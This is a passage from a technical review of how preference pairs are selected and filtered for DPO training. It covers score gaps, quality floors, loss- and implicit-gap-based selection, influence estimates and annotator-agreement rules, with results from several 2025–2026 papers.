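| Medium | 940, 860, 720, 600, 350 | 940 over 350 | 940 over 720, 600 and 350; 860 over 350 |
| Impossible | 420, 300, 250, 180, 60 | 420 over 60 | No pair |

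The easy prompt yields nothing because its scores are equal, even if the answers differ in ways that matter to a reader.

On the medium prompt, best-versus-worst pairing uses one of the ten possible pairs. It leaves out the three middle answers, even though they are closest to what the model usually writes. The DharmaOCR rule uses four pairs, but it also never compares 860 with 720.

On the impossible prompt, best-versus-worst pairing trains the model to prefer one failed answer to another. The floor prevents this by removing the prompt, so the model's behaviour there depends on what it learns from other prompts. This can discard a useful pair, for example if the answer rated 420 admits that the page is illegible and the one rated 60 invents its contents.

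For tasks where answers are simply right or wrong, we can calculate how often a prompt yields a pair. If the model is right with probability q, then n samples include both a right and a wrong answer with probability

1 − qⁿ − (1 − q)ⁿ

With five samples, a prompt that the model gets right with probability q yields a pair 94% of the time for q = 0.5, 41% for q = 0.1 or 0.9, and 5% for q = 0.01 or 0.99. Prompts of medium difficulty therefore dominate the training data even if the developer chose prompts evenly across difficulty levels. Drawing more samples recovers some of the easy and hard prompts. With 200 samples, a prompt that the model gets right 1% of the time has an 87% chance of yielding a pair.

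Graded scores have the same problem when few answers reach the floor. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a filter that tries up to five answers per prompt and drops the prompt if none passes. It also plots how many prompts each model lost this way, which would be useful for any recipe with a floor.

### More samples, worse rejected answers

Sampling more answers per prompt gives best-versus-worst pairing a better chosen answer and a worse rejected one. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested whether this improves the trained model. They used two versions each of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, sampled answers to UltraFeedback prompts, scored them with a reward model and trained with DPO. Llama-3-8B-Instruct began with a length-controlled win rate of 23.8% on AlpacaEval. Training raised it to 45.2% with five samples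 per prompt and 46.9% with 20, but only to 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

To find better pairs, they sampled 200 answers per prompt and computed the mean and standard deviation of the scores. They picked seven of these answers: the best, the worst, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. Seven answers form 21 pairs, so they trained 21 versions of each model.

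The best results usually came from pairing an answer two standard deviations above the mean with one two standard deviations below it. This gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a win rate of 48.2%, about 3 points higher than pairing the best and worst of five samples. The advantage was larger when both methods used the same 200 samples. When the chosen answer was the best one, replacing the worst answer with one two standard deviations below the mean as the rejected answer raised the win rate from 43.1% to 48.1%.

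They repeated part of the experiment with 400 samples per prompt. The table gives win rates in percent.

| Rejected answer | Best answer chosen | Answer 2 deviations above the mean chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | 42.0 | 39.4 |
| 2 deviations below the mean | 49.1 | 50.7 |
| 1 deviation below | 48.3 | 48.4 |
| Mean | 48.2 | 46.8 |
| 1 deviation above | 42.3 | 35.2 |
| 2 deviations above | 28.4 | |

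When the best answer was the chosen one, it made little difference whether the rejected answer was average or two standard deviations below average. These results are stronger evidence for avoiding close pairs and the very worst answers than for any exact quality level for the rejected answer.

Xiao and colleagues recommend a simpler method, pairing the best of all the samples with the worst of five random ones. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for two standard deviations below the mean, but for normally distributed scores it averages only 1.2 below. That still seems to be good enough, because results improved for all four models as the number of samples rose from 5 to 200, apart from a slight drop for one model at the end. At 400 samples, their method reached 49.1%, against 42.0% for best-versus-worst pairing. The gain over earlier work is small, however, because the paper that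 introduced SimPO, a variant of DPO, had already reported 48.2% for DPO with five samples.

Xiao and colleagues attribute the poor results of training on the very worst answers to overfitting. They argue that as the number of samples grows, the score gap between the best and worst answers widens, so the model separates the pair easily and soon has little left to learn from it. Consistent with this, best-versus-worst pairs produced the lowest training loss but not the highest win rate. However, the DPO loss does not include score gaps, so the explanation holds only if the two texts also become easier for the model to tell apart.

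The worst answers may also fail in unusual ways. In a normal distribution, the worst of 200 samples is about 2.7 standard deviations below the mean, not much further than the answer that worked well. Such a small difference would better explain the five-point drop if many of the worst answers were garbled or cut off. The model would then be learning to avoid failures that it produces about once in 200 attempts.

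The worst of a few samples is less extreme than the worst of many. In *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator on four images per prompt. Using only the pair with the widest score gap gave better results than using all six pairs, and using only the pair with the narrowest gap gave the worst results. In their example, the images score 0.9, 0.1, 0.07 and 0.05, so three of the six pairs compare poor images that barely differ.

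Their own method uses every image, weighting each by its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. In the example, the best image gets a weight of 1.7 and the others get −0.5, −0.6 and −0.6. This did better than best-versus-worst pairing, so the middle-ranked images were worth keeping once their weights reflected their scores. The method still skips any prompt whose images all score the same.

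### Dropping prompts that produce poor rejected answers

In *R.I.P*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) treat a bad rejected answer as evidence of a poor prompt. They assume that poor prompts produce answers that vary widely and are often bad, so they filter prompts by the quality of the rejected answer and by the score gap. *R.I.P* reports that this filtering improved Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's results over unfiltered data by 9.4% on length-controlled AlpacaEval and 8.7% on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark.

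*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) applies this method to pairs built from public chatbot conversations. The rejected response must score at least −1 on a reward model and reach a minimum length, and the score gap must be at most 1. According to the paper, large gaps often come from unclear prompts that the responses interpret differently. The usual rule sets a minimum gap instead. A prompt whose responses score 930, 900, 880, 860 and 800 would suit this paper's rule well, but the DharmaOCR rule would take no pair from it.

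Both approaches can help if they address different problems. A minimum gap removes pairs with unreliable labels, while a maximum gap removes prompts that may be unclear. But answers also vary widely when a clear prompt is hard for the model. The medium prompt in the example produced one excellent answer and one very poor one. A maximum gap would probably remove it, although the model could learn a lot from it. A minimum length has a similar drawback, because it removes prompts that call for a short answer.

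*Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) proposes improving weak prompts instead of dropping them. Better prompts raise the quality of the rejected answers, which narrows the gap between them and the chosen ones. The paper argues that the model learns more from these pairs because DPO gives little weight to pairs that the model already separates widely. Every pair starts with the same weight, so this advantage can appear only as training proceeds.

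### Chosen quality and contrast

*R.I.P* changes the prompts, chosen answers and rejected answers together, so its gains do not show which of them matters. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* studies chosen and rejected answers separately. Its experiments start from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that has not had preference training. A reward model sorted five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt into quality tiers, and the researchers trained on different combinations of tiers. Before this training, Tülu-3-8B-SFT had a length-controlled win rate of 12.7% on AlpacaEval.

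| Chosen response | Rejected response | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| Best | High | 33.6% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% |

Lowering the chosen response from best to low cost 10.7 points. Raising the rejected response from worst to high cost only 2.9.

A second experiment replaced only the rejected responses. Widening the average quality gap between chosen and rejected responses from 1.9 to 3.5 raised the win rate by 1.4 points, and widening it from 1.3 to 4.5 raised it by 0.8. When the researchers instead improved both responses and kept the gap about the same, the win rate rose by 7.1 to 8.7 points. They also cite 2024 work by Khaki and colleagues, in which a randomly picked rejected response worked about as well as the worst one.

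The paper's theory offers a reason. If chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently, the ideal DPO model gives each response y a probability proportional to

π₀(y) × [w(y)/l(y)]^(1/β)

where w(y) is how often y appears as the chosen response and l(y) how often it appears as the rejected one. A poor response that is almost never chosen already has a ratio near zero. Making it a more frequent rejected response changes little.

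The researchers conclude that the quality of the chosen responses limits how good the model can become, which would justify a high quality floor for those responses. But the formula is undefined for responses that appear in neither set, because their ratio is zero divided by zero. How a trained model treats those responses depends on how it generalises.

### Learning a direction from weak answers

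Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that the difference between two responses can teach a model to do better than either of them. They first tested this with the number of bold section headers, which is easy to count. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 per answer before training.

| Training | Headers per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitate answers with 9 headers | 24.6 |
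| Imitate answers with 3 headers | 4.4 |
| Imitate answers with 2 headers | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 headers over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headers over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headers over 3 | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate answers with three headers lowered its header count towards three, but training it to prefer those same answers to ones with two headers raised the count to 81.1, and the model ended up turning nearly every word into a header. It learned from the pairs that more headers are better, but not when to stop. A floor of six headers on the chosen response would have removed all these pairs. Preventing the excess would have required pairs in which an answer with too many headers was the rejected response.

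The same thing happened on a smaller scale with general quality. Geng and colleagues removed from UltraFeedback every response by a model about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 57.8 over eight benchmarks before training, 54.0 after imitating the remaining chosen responses, and 59.0 after DPO on the pairs instead. The corresponding averages for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 were 63.9, 56.1 and 64.5. In another test, training the larger model to prefer its own answers to the smaller model's raised its average from 63.9 to 64.3, while training with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2.

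They then built a full training set without a strong model or a judge. For about 265,000 prompts, a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion parameters generated the chosen response, and the version with 1.5 billion generated the rejected one. They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on these pairs and compared its average score on 11 benchmarks with that of the official Tülu 3 model, whose data relied on much larger models and on GPT-4o as a judge. Most of the benchmarks do not use a judging model.

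| Preference data | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 57.2 |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Llama 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | 63.0 |

GPT-4o rated the chosen responses at 3.98 out of 5 in the best of these sets and 4.44 in the original data. It agreed with only 80.5% of the labels based on model size, but relabelling the pairs with GPT-4o gave an average of 62.9, which is no improvement.

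To see how large the difference must be, Geng and colleagues paired all seven sizes of Qwen 2.5 with one another, which gave 21 datasets. Results improved as the average quality difference grew to about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. This figure is an average over a whole dataset, in which some rejected responses were better than the chosen ones, so it doesn't show how large the gap in a single pair should be.

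The quality of the chosen responses mattered less, and mostly when it was low. Chosen responses from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which is much weaker than Tülu-3-8B-SFT, gave smaller gains than their quality difference predicted. Once the chosen responses were as good as those of the model being trained, better ones added little. This supports setting the floor relative to that model and keeping it low, since even the weakest set added 2.1 points.

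Tülu-3-8B-SFT got worse when it was trained on pairs of strong responses, one from the 72-billion-parameter model and the other from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. Both responses became less likely during training, and Geng and colleagues suspect this is harmful when both are much better than the model's own answers. The responses in each pair were also close in quality, so the experiment does not separate the two possible causes.

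This study and *What Matters in Data for DPO?* both started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT but reached different conclusions about the value of better chosen responses. This is partly because one relies mainly on AlpacaEval and the other on an average of 11 benchmarks, including AlpacaEval. The low-tier responses may also have been worse than the model's own, in which case the results of both studies would suggest a smaller gain. Even so, training on pairs with a low-tier response chosen over the worst one raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 12.7% to 25.8%, more than half of the total improvement.

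Geng and colleagues also prove a simplified version of their claim for logistic regression. A student and two teachers each classify points by a direction in space, and accuracy depends only on the angle between that direction and the true one. Training moves the student along the stronger teacher's direction minus the weaker teacher's. This difference always has a component in the true direction, even if the student is better than both teachers. The rest is the teachers' errors, which are nearly perpendicular to the student's errors when there are many dimensions, and so rarely reinforce them. If the student has 80% accuracy and the teachers have 70% and 60%, most teacher pairs improve the student once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

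But the gain can be tiny. If the teachers' errors are unrelated to each other, this student can reach only about 80.2%, and training for too long lowers it towards 57%, below both teachers. If the teachers share the same errors, as models from one family might, the errors mostly cancel and the peak rises to about 87%. The theorem therefore explains why weak pairs can help, but not why they helped as much as they did.

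A model that learns from the difference between chosen and rejected responses picks up every consistent difference, including unwanted ones. Training on the Qwen 3B and 1.5B pairs lowered Tülu-3-8B-SFT's average score for resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) from 90.1 to 74.7. The larger Qwen model scores 57.6 on resistance and the smaller one 71.1, so Geng and colleagues suggest that the pairs taught the model to be less resistant. This explanation is incomplete, because the Llama pairs also lowered resistance, to 82.0, even though the larger Llama model is more resistant than the smaller one. A floor on overall quality would not catch this problem, since the chosen responses were better in most other respects.

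## Filtering by what the model already finds easy or hard

A score-gap rule or a quality floor keeps the same pairs whichever model trains on them, but other filters depend on the model. To apply one, a developer trains a copy of the model, or uses a similar model that has finished training, and selects pairs by that model's loss or implicit gap. Researchers have reported gains both from dropping the hardest pairs and from keeping only the hardest tenth. The most contested pairs are those that the trained model ranks in the opposite order to their labels. Dropping them often raises chat scores, but may also remove the data that would have corrected the model's errors.

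### Three kinds of hard pair

A pair can be hard because the external score gap is small, meaning a separate scorer gives the two responses similar scores. It can also be hard because the trained model's implicit gap is near zero, meaning training has not yet separated the responses. Finally, it can be hard because the implicit gap has the wrong sign, meaning training has favoured the response labelled worse. The table gives four invented pairs.

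| Pair | External score gap | Implicit gap | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 4 | 3 | 0.05 |
| Unlearned | 4 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| Close | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.64 |
| Contradicted | 4 | −3 | 3.05 |

Requiring a score gap of at least 1 drops only the close pair. The DPO loss falls steadily as the implicit gap rises, so a rule that keeps the half of the pairs with the lowest loss drops the close pair and the contradicted one. A rule that keeps the pairs with the smallest implicit gaps selects the contradicted pair first if it uses signed gaps, and the close pair first if it uses absolute values.

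External and implicit gaps correlate only weakly, but Deng and colleagues report a strong correlation between the implicit gaps of models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. Implicit gaps therefore contain information that is partly shared between models but that a reward model's scores do not capture.

### Dropping the pairs with the highest loss

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, propose Selective DPO, which works as follows.

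1. Split the dataset at random into halves and train a copy of the starting model on each half with DPO.
2. Use each copy to compute the loss on the half it has not seen, so that memorised labels do not make a pair look easy.
3. Repeat with two more random splits and average the three losses for each pair.
4. Keep the pairs with the lowest average loss, such as the easiest half of UltraFeedback.
5. Train the starting model on these pairs with DPO, in order from easiest to hardest.

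They first checked that some pairs are consistently harder to learn than others. For 300 test pairs, they recorded the training step after which the implicit gap stayed above 0.4. The models learned the pairs in much the same order across 40 runs, which used four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters and varied the training data. The average loss on unseen pairs had a correlation of about 0.93 with this step, so it can be used as a substitute that takes less compute.

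| Benchmark | Mistral-7B, all pairs | Mistral-7B, easiest half | Llama-3-8B, all pairs | Llama-3-8B, easiest half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate | 12.5% | 28.9% | 15.5% | 25.3% |
| Length-controlled win rate | 15.1% | 27.1% | 18.2% | 24.9% |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 10.4% | 17.0% | 15.9% | 24.1% |

The paper's headline gain of 9 to 16 points refers to the first row. The length-adjusted gains are 12.0 and 6.7 points, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours longer responses. They took the results for ordinary DPO from an earlier paper, so some of the difference may come from tuning. But in their own controlled runs, which used the learning rate that suited ordinary DPO and a reward model as judge, four models did better when trained on the easier pairs of two datasets than on all the pairs. Shuffling the easy pairs worked about as well as sorting them, so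 most of the benefit came from leaving out the hard ones.

Their explanation is that hard pairs exceed the model's capacity. To test it, they trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes on a 7,000-pair dataset, adding pairs from easiest to hardest, and fitted a curve to the results. The best share to keep was 64% for the model with 3 billion parameters, 71% for 7 billion and 81% for 14 billion. These results fit the capacity explanation, but they also fit a simpler one. Larger models may rank more pairs in the labelled order, in which case a rule that dropped only the pairs a model ranked the other way would also keep more data as models grew.

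### Wrong labels or hard tasks

Gao and colleagues conclude that mislabeling is not the main reason training on the hardest pairs lowers Mistral-7B's performance. They reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of the 7,000 pairs, which should have helped if the labels were wrong, but performance still declined when training reached those pairs.

This test is limited because it also reverses correct labels. If 30% of the hard pairs were mislabelled, reversing them all would leave 70% mislabelled. The result is therefore evidence that most of the hard pairs are not mislabelled, but a large minority still could be. Reversing only the labels that a reward model classified as wrong raised the length-controlled win rate by just 0.3 points for Mistral-7B and 0.9 for Llama-3-8B. These small gains are better evidence that bad labels are only part of the problem, although the reward model may have missed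 many of them.

The paper's examples suggest that the harder pairs include both some that seem mislabeled and some that are demanding tasks. In one of the three hardest pairs, the prompt asks for punctuation to be added to a short headline. The chosen response adds a long passage about the Alaskan coast, while the rejected response just punctuates the headline. Around the 60th percentile of difficulty, however, the labels look correct and the tasks are demanding. One prompt asks for the sum of 62,944,725 and 438,869,736,559,012, and only the chosen response gets it right. Another asks for a translation from Japanese into Filipino. A filter that kept the easiest half would drop both.

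### Keeping the smallest implicit gaps

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend nearly the opposite. They compute implicit reward gaps with a Llama 3 model that has finished preference training, then train a different model on the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps. They reason that DPO gives more weight to pairs with smaller gaps, so a model should learn the most from them.

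That argument applies to the gaps of the model being trained, not to those of the finished model that selects the pairs. The paper also describes negative gaps as undesirable, yet it ranks pairs by the signed value of the gap, so the pairs that the finished model contradicts most strongly are selected first. If both methods scored pairs with the same model, this one would keep exactly the pairs that Selective DPO drops first.

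They tested the method on four datasets. For chat, they trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT with DPO and measured its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2. They also trained 2-billion-parameter reward models and measured how often these ranked answers correctly in the reasoning part of the RewardBench test. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Chat, smallest gaps | Chat, random 10% | Chat, all pairs | Reasoning, smallest gaps | Reasoning, random 10% | Reasoning, all pairs |
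|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP (human votes) | 17.9 | 16.6 | 17.8 | 55.3 | 55.9 | 56.2 |
| Skywork | 20.6 | 19.6 | 18.1 | 61.4 | 63.4 | 83.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 | 69.0 | 68.9 | 70.6 |
| RLHFlow | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.7 | 69.9 | 75.6 | 77.2 |

On chat, the selected pairs beat a random tenth by about 1 point on every dataset and roughly matched or beat the full data. On reasoning, the full data gave better results every time, by 22 points on Skywork. Qi and colleagues write that their method surpasses full-data training in over 67.5% of cases, but in their reward-model table it does so in 11 of 20.

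The most extreme pairs appear to be bad ones. On SHP, keeping 10% gave an overall RewardBench accuracy of 70.6%, close to the 70.1% for all the data, but keeping only the lowest 5% gave 62.8%. The drop is more likely to come from a high proportion of wrong labels in the lowest 5% than from a lack of data. That 5% is about 19,000 pairs, whereas 10% of UltraFeedback is only about 6,000 and produced a reward model with 73.3% accuracy.

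The size of the subset may explain some of the conflict with Selective DPO. Qi and colleagues tested a method they attribute to Gao and colleagues, also keeping 10% of the data, and on chat it never beat random selection. But Gao and colleagues recommend keeping at least half the data, and report that keeping too little leaves only the simplest pairs and lowers performance. Deng and colleagues' subsets with implicit gaps near zero also did worse than random ones, so small implicit gaps are not reliably better even when the subset is small.

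### Dropping what the model has already learned

Earlier studies had found gains from choosing pairs with large external gaps and from choosing pairs with small implicit gaps. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, combine the two. In the ideal DPO solution, the implicit gap equals the difference in reward, so the distance between them measures how much the model still has to learn. They call their measure alignment potential:

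|external score gap| − |implicit gap|

The measure rises with the external gap and falls with the implicit gap, so each of the earlier recommendations uses one half of the formula. In the table of invented pairs, the measure is 3.8 for the unlearned pair, 1 for the learned pair and 0.2 for the close pair. A filter that required only a minimum score gap would keep the learned pair, and one that required only a small implicit gap would keep the close pair.

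The absolute values determine how contradicted pairs rank. In one real example, the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 higher, while the language model had an implicit gap of −5.5. Without absolute values, the difference is 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average, and the pair would rank among the most valuable. With them, the difference is 0.7, below that version's average of about 1.3. Huang and colleagues took the top 10% of pairs under each version, and GPT-4 agreed with more of the labels in the version with absolute values.

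Keeping the top 40% of pairs by alignment potential gave a higher length-controlled win rate than keeping a random 40%, by 2.5 points for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and 6.2 points for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. Selecting by alignment potential also worked better than selecting by either gap alone.

DPO's implicit gap is zero before training, so the method uses SimPO's instead, which is β times the difference in average log-probability per token. This weakens the theory behind the method, because SimPO's gap shows which response the starting model is more likely to write, not what it has learned from preferences. The gap also has different units from the reward model's scores, so β has to be tuned. The measure ranks pairs by external gap alone when β is near zero, and by implicit gap alone when β is very large.

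*ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that β already acts as a hidden filter within SimPO's loss. The push on a pair is proportional to β·σ(−βΔ), where Δ is the average log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. (This formula omits SimPO's target margin.) At β = 5, the push is 4.6 for a pair with Δ = −0.5 and 0.38 for one with Δ = 0.5. At β = 10, it is 9.9 and 0.07. A larger β almost stops training on pairs that the model already ranks as labelled and concentrates it on pairs the model ranks the other way.

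Their method replaces this side effect with an explicit threshold, ξ. They divide Δ by the absolute sum of the two average log-probabilities, which gives a gap between −1 and 1. Training pushes each pair's gap up towards ξ and nearly stops pushing once the gap exceeds it. They set ξ using the distribution of gaps before training. For two datasets scored by a strong reward model, which they say tends to produce close pairs, they used the 95th percentile, which gave 0.28 and 0.35. For two datasets scored by a weaker reward model, they used the 99.9th percentile, which gave 0.45 and 0.9. By this rule, a threshold of 0.35 would have been far too low for the dataset that got 0.9.

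The method improved SimPO's length-controlled win rates by 1.9 to 3.3 points in four settings. The results changed by about 1 point when Fan and colleagues moved the percentile from 95 to 90, or from 99.9 to 97. Those ranges are narrow, and at least 90% of the pairs started below the threshold in every run, so the experiments provide little evidence about heavy filtering.

### Value for a particular model

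Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that a preference pair's value depends on the model, since a pair that helps one model may harm another. They estimate this value with an influence function, which multiplies the gradient of the loss on that pair by the average gradient on a separate validation set. A positive result means that a small training step on the pair should also lower the validation loss.

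Zhang and colleagues trained two small models on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs, sorted the pairs by influence into three equal groups, and continued training on each group separately. With the lowest-influence group, the loss on test pairs rose and the average implicit gap fell below zero. With the highest group, the test loss fell at first but then rose even as the average gap kept growing, which suggests that the model was separating a few pairs widely at the expense of many others. Only the middle group gave steady improvement, so the truncated influence function keeps pairs from the middle of the range. They attribute the highest group's failure to noise in the validation labels, which makes matching those labels perfectly a poor goal.

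Computing influence for 5,000 pairs took about 10 hours with a 1-billion-parameter model. The researchers replaced it with two measures that take about five minutes in total: the implicit gap, and the difference between the model's loss on a pair and the loss of a copy trained on the validation set. They kept pairs in the middle range of both measures.

Across five models of 410 million to 8 billion parameters and two training methods, they report an average relative improvement of 13.58% over training on all the data, while using 50% to 64% of it. Win rates, measured against each model before preference training, rose by about 9 percentage points on average. For Llama-3.1-8B trained with DPO, the AlpacaEval win rate rose from 78.4% to 87.1%, compared with 80.9% for pairs selected by Huang and colleagues' measure. On Qwen3-8B, the two selection methods performed almost equally well.

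The evidence that a preference pair's value depends on the model is mixed. The selected sets overlapped more within a family of models than between families, but this does not prove that training on another model's selection does harm. Gao and colleagues found that training a 7-billion-parameter model on pairs ranked by a 3-billion-parameter one still helped, though slightly less than using the larger model's own ranking. When Qi and colleagues selected pairs with models from three families, the resulting reward models scored within about 1 point of one another. Matching the filter to the model seems to bring a modest gain. There is less direct evidence for the stronger claim that the same pair helps one model and harms another.

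### How a filter can protect the model's errors

When a model has learned a wrong preference, the correct labels contradict it and have the highest loss. A filter that drops high-loss pairs removes the pairs with those labels first and keeps pairs whose labels match the model's error, because their loss is low.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs of a confident answer and a hedged one. In 900 of them the confident answer is usually better, and 90% of the labels favour it. In the other 100 the confident answer is false, and 80% of the labels favour the hedged one. A scoring model that has learned only to prefer confident answers will contradict 90 labels in the first group and 80 in the second. If the filter drops all 170 pairs, only 20 pairs remain in the second group, and their labels all favour the false answer. Even if the final model could have told the two groups apart, it now has no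 examples that would train it to treat them differently.

This is the agreement filter described earlier, with a copy of the model as the scorer. If the scoring models rank more than half of the pairs in the labelled order, their rankings will match the label on almost every pair in the easiest half.

Whether the filter does more good than harm depends on who is usually right when the model and the label disagree. If the model is right with probability a, the label with probability b, and their errors are independent, then the label is right in this share of disagreements:

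b(1 − a) / [b(1 − a) + a(1 − b)]

When 80% of labels are correct and the model is 90% accurate, only 31% of the pairs where the model and the label disagree are labeled correctly, so dropping those pairs mostly removes labeling mistakes. For a model that is 60% accurate, the share is 73%, and the filter mostly removes pairs that would have corrected the model. The same filter can therefore help on topics the model knows well and do harm on topics where it is weak.

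Huang and colleagues offer support for both sides of this argument. They prove that, in a simplified setting, always training on the pair whose current gap is furthest from its target gap takes fewer than half as many steps as choosing pairs at random. Contradicted pairs are often the furthest from their targets, so this rule tends to put them first. But the proof assumes that the rewards are correct. Real reward models make mistakes, so their practical measure ranks contradicted pairs lower.

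### What the benchmarks leave open

There is substantial evidence that contradicted pairs lower measured performance, including Gao and colleagues' controlled runs on four models and the rising test loss in Zhang and colleagues' lowest-influence group. But these pairs can still be useful. *ξ-DPO* gives them the most weight and still improves on SimPO. When Zhang and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models only on the pairs their filter had dropped, the trained models beat the starting models in 11 of 12 comparisons, though the dropped pairs also included very easy ones.

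The table shows scores from Gao and colleagues' appendix on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The scores give some support to the worry about protected errors.

| Model | Before preference training | DPO on all pairs | DPO on the easiest half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 40.7 | 30.4 | 14.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 50.6 | 54.8 | 48.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 81.4 | 82.8 | 80.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 41.9 | 44.4 | 43.7 |

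All four models scored lower on GSM8K with the filter than without it, and Mistral-7B lost more than half of its remaining score while its AlpacaEval win rate more than doubled. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised its GSM8K score to 28.6. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop to the filter removing mathematics pairs and to the model often giving correct answers in a conversational style that the scoring program did not accept. Only the first reason supports the argument about errors. Qi and colleagues' reward models also got worse at reasoning, even though their method keeps the hard pairs, so selecting either easy or hard pairs can upset the balance of subjects.

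A chat win rate would reveal a protected error only if the error were common. Suppose a filter lowers a model's chance of winning from 80% to 20% on one kind of question that makes up 2% of the benchmark. The overall win rate falls by 1.2 points. With AlpacaEval's 805 questions, the standard error is about 1.5 points at a win rate of 25%. The gain from removing bad labels elsewhere could also easily hide the loss.

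The judge may also make the same error. GPT-4 rated the answers in UltraFeedback and a later version judges AlpacaEval, so a filter that strengthens a preference both versions have would look like an improvement. Gao and colleagues suggest using a benchmark such as AlpacaEval to choose what share of pairs to keep. A developer who does this will choose the share that suits the benchmark's questions and judge, even if a less strict filter would have kept the corrections the model needed for other tasks.

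## Keeping only pairs on which annotators agree

A filter that relies on a model can repeat that model's mistakes. Some developers instead ask several people to label each pair and discard the pairs on which they disagree. This removes many labelling mistakes, but it also removes questions on which people honestly differ. Developers often can't tell from the votes alone whether a disagreement came from a mistake or a real difference of opinion.

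### Majority, minimum-agreement and unanimity rules

Under a majority rule, the response with more votes becomes the chosen one, so only a tie leaves a pair without a chosen response. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example of two summaries with 11 votes each. A unanimity rule keeps a pair only if every annotator picked the same response. A minimum-agreement rule falls between the two and requires, for example, four votes out of five. Agreement can also be combined with other signals. *RA-DPO* (2026) uses it with a model's confidence to rank training pairs for sexism detection.

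Other rules use ratings instead of votes. Annotators for the *HelpSteer2* (2024) dataset rated each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5. The developers kept a pair only if the annotators' ratings of each response were within 2 points of one another, which removed about 10% of the samples.

Agreeing on ratings is different from agreeing on which response is better. Suppose one annotator rates two responses 4 and 2, and another rates them 2 and 4. The filter keeps the pair even though the annotators prefer different responses. If one annotator instead rates them 5 and 4 and the other rates them 2 and 1, both prefer the first response, but the filter drops the pair because one annotator is stricter.

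### What unanimity does to the log-odds

Suppose a share p of people prefer response A to response B, and k annotators vote independently. All of them choose A with probability p^k, and all choose B with probability (1 − p)^k. The odds among the unanimous pairs are therefore

p^k / (1 − p)^k = [p/(1 − p)]^k

and taking logarithms gives

log-odds among kept pairs = k × original log-odds

Keeping only pairs on which all annotators agree is a form of label-dependent selection. A vote is kept only if the other k − 1 annotators vote the same way, which happens more often for the more popular response. The table shows the effect with three annotators. Majority voting keeps every pair, so it needs only one column.

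| Share of people preferring A | Pairs that pass unanimity | A's share among unanimous pairs | A's share under majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 28% | 77% | 65% |
| 70% | 37% | 93% | 78% |
| 95% | 86% | over 99.9% | 99% |

If three annotators must all agree for a pair to be kept, a question that splits people 60/40 passes 28% of the time, and the labels that remain split 77/23. A 95/5 question passes 86% of the time. The filter therefore makes contested questions both look more settled and become rarer. If a dataset starts with 1,000 pairs of each kind, about 280 contested pairs and 858 of the others remain, so the contested pairs fall from half of the data to about a quarter.

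These two effects oppose each other. At β = 0.1, the ideal DPO model makes A 58 times more likely relative to B for a 60/40 preference, but about 190,000 times more likely after the unanimity filter. Early in training, however, how strongly the model is pushed towards A depends on how many more labels favour A than B. With one label each, 1,000 contested pairs give 600 labels for A and 400 for B, a surplus of 200. The unanimity filter leaves 216 against 64, a surplus of 152, while majority voting gives 648 against 352, a surplus of 296. After one short pass over the data, a model trained on unanimous pairs may therefore have moved less on contested questions than one trained on single labels, although the more extreme target matters more with longer training.

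If the votes follow the Bradley–Terry model, keeping only unanimous pairs multiplies every true gap by the same factor, so it preserves the ranking of responses. A developer with three annotators per pair could restore the original target by raising β from 0.1 to 0.3, but this would not bring back the missing contested pairs. Changing β cannot exactly correct for majority voting, because the factor is not constant. With three annotators, majority voting multiplies the log-odds by about 1.5 near an even split and by about 1.7 at 95/5.

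### How much data a consensus rule removes

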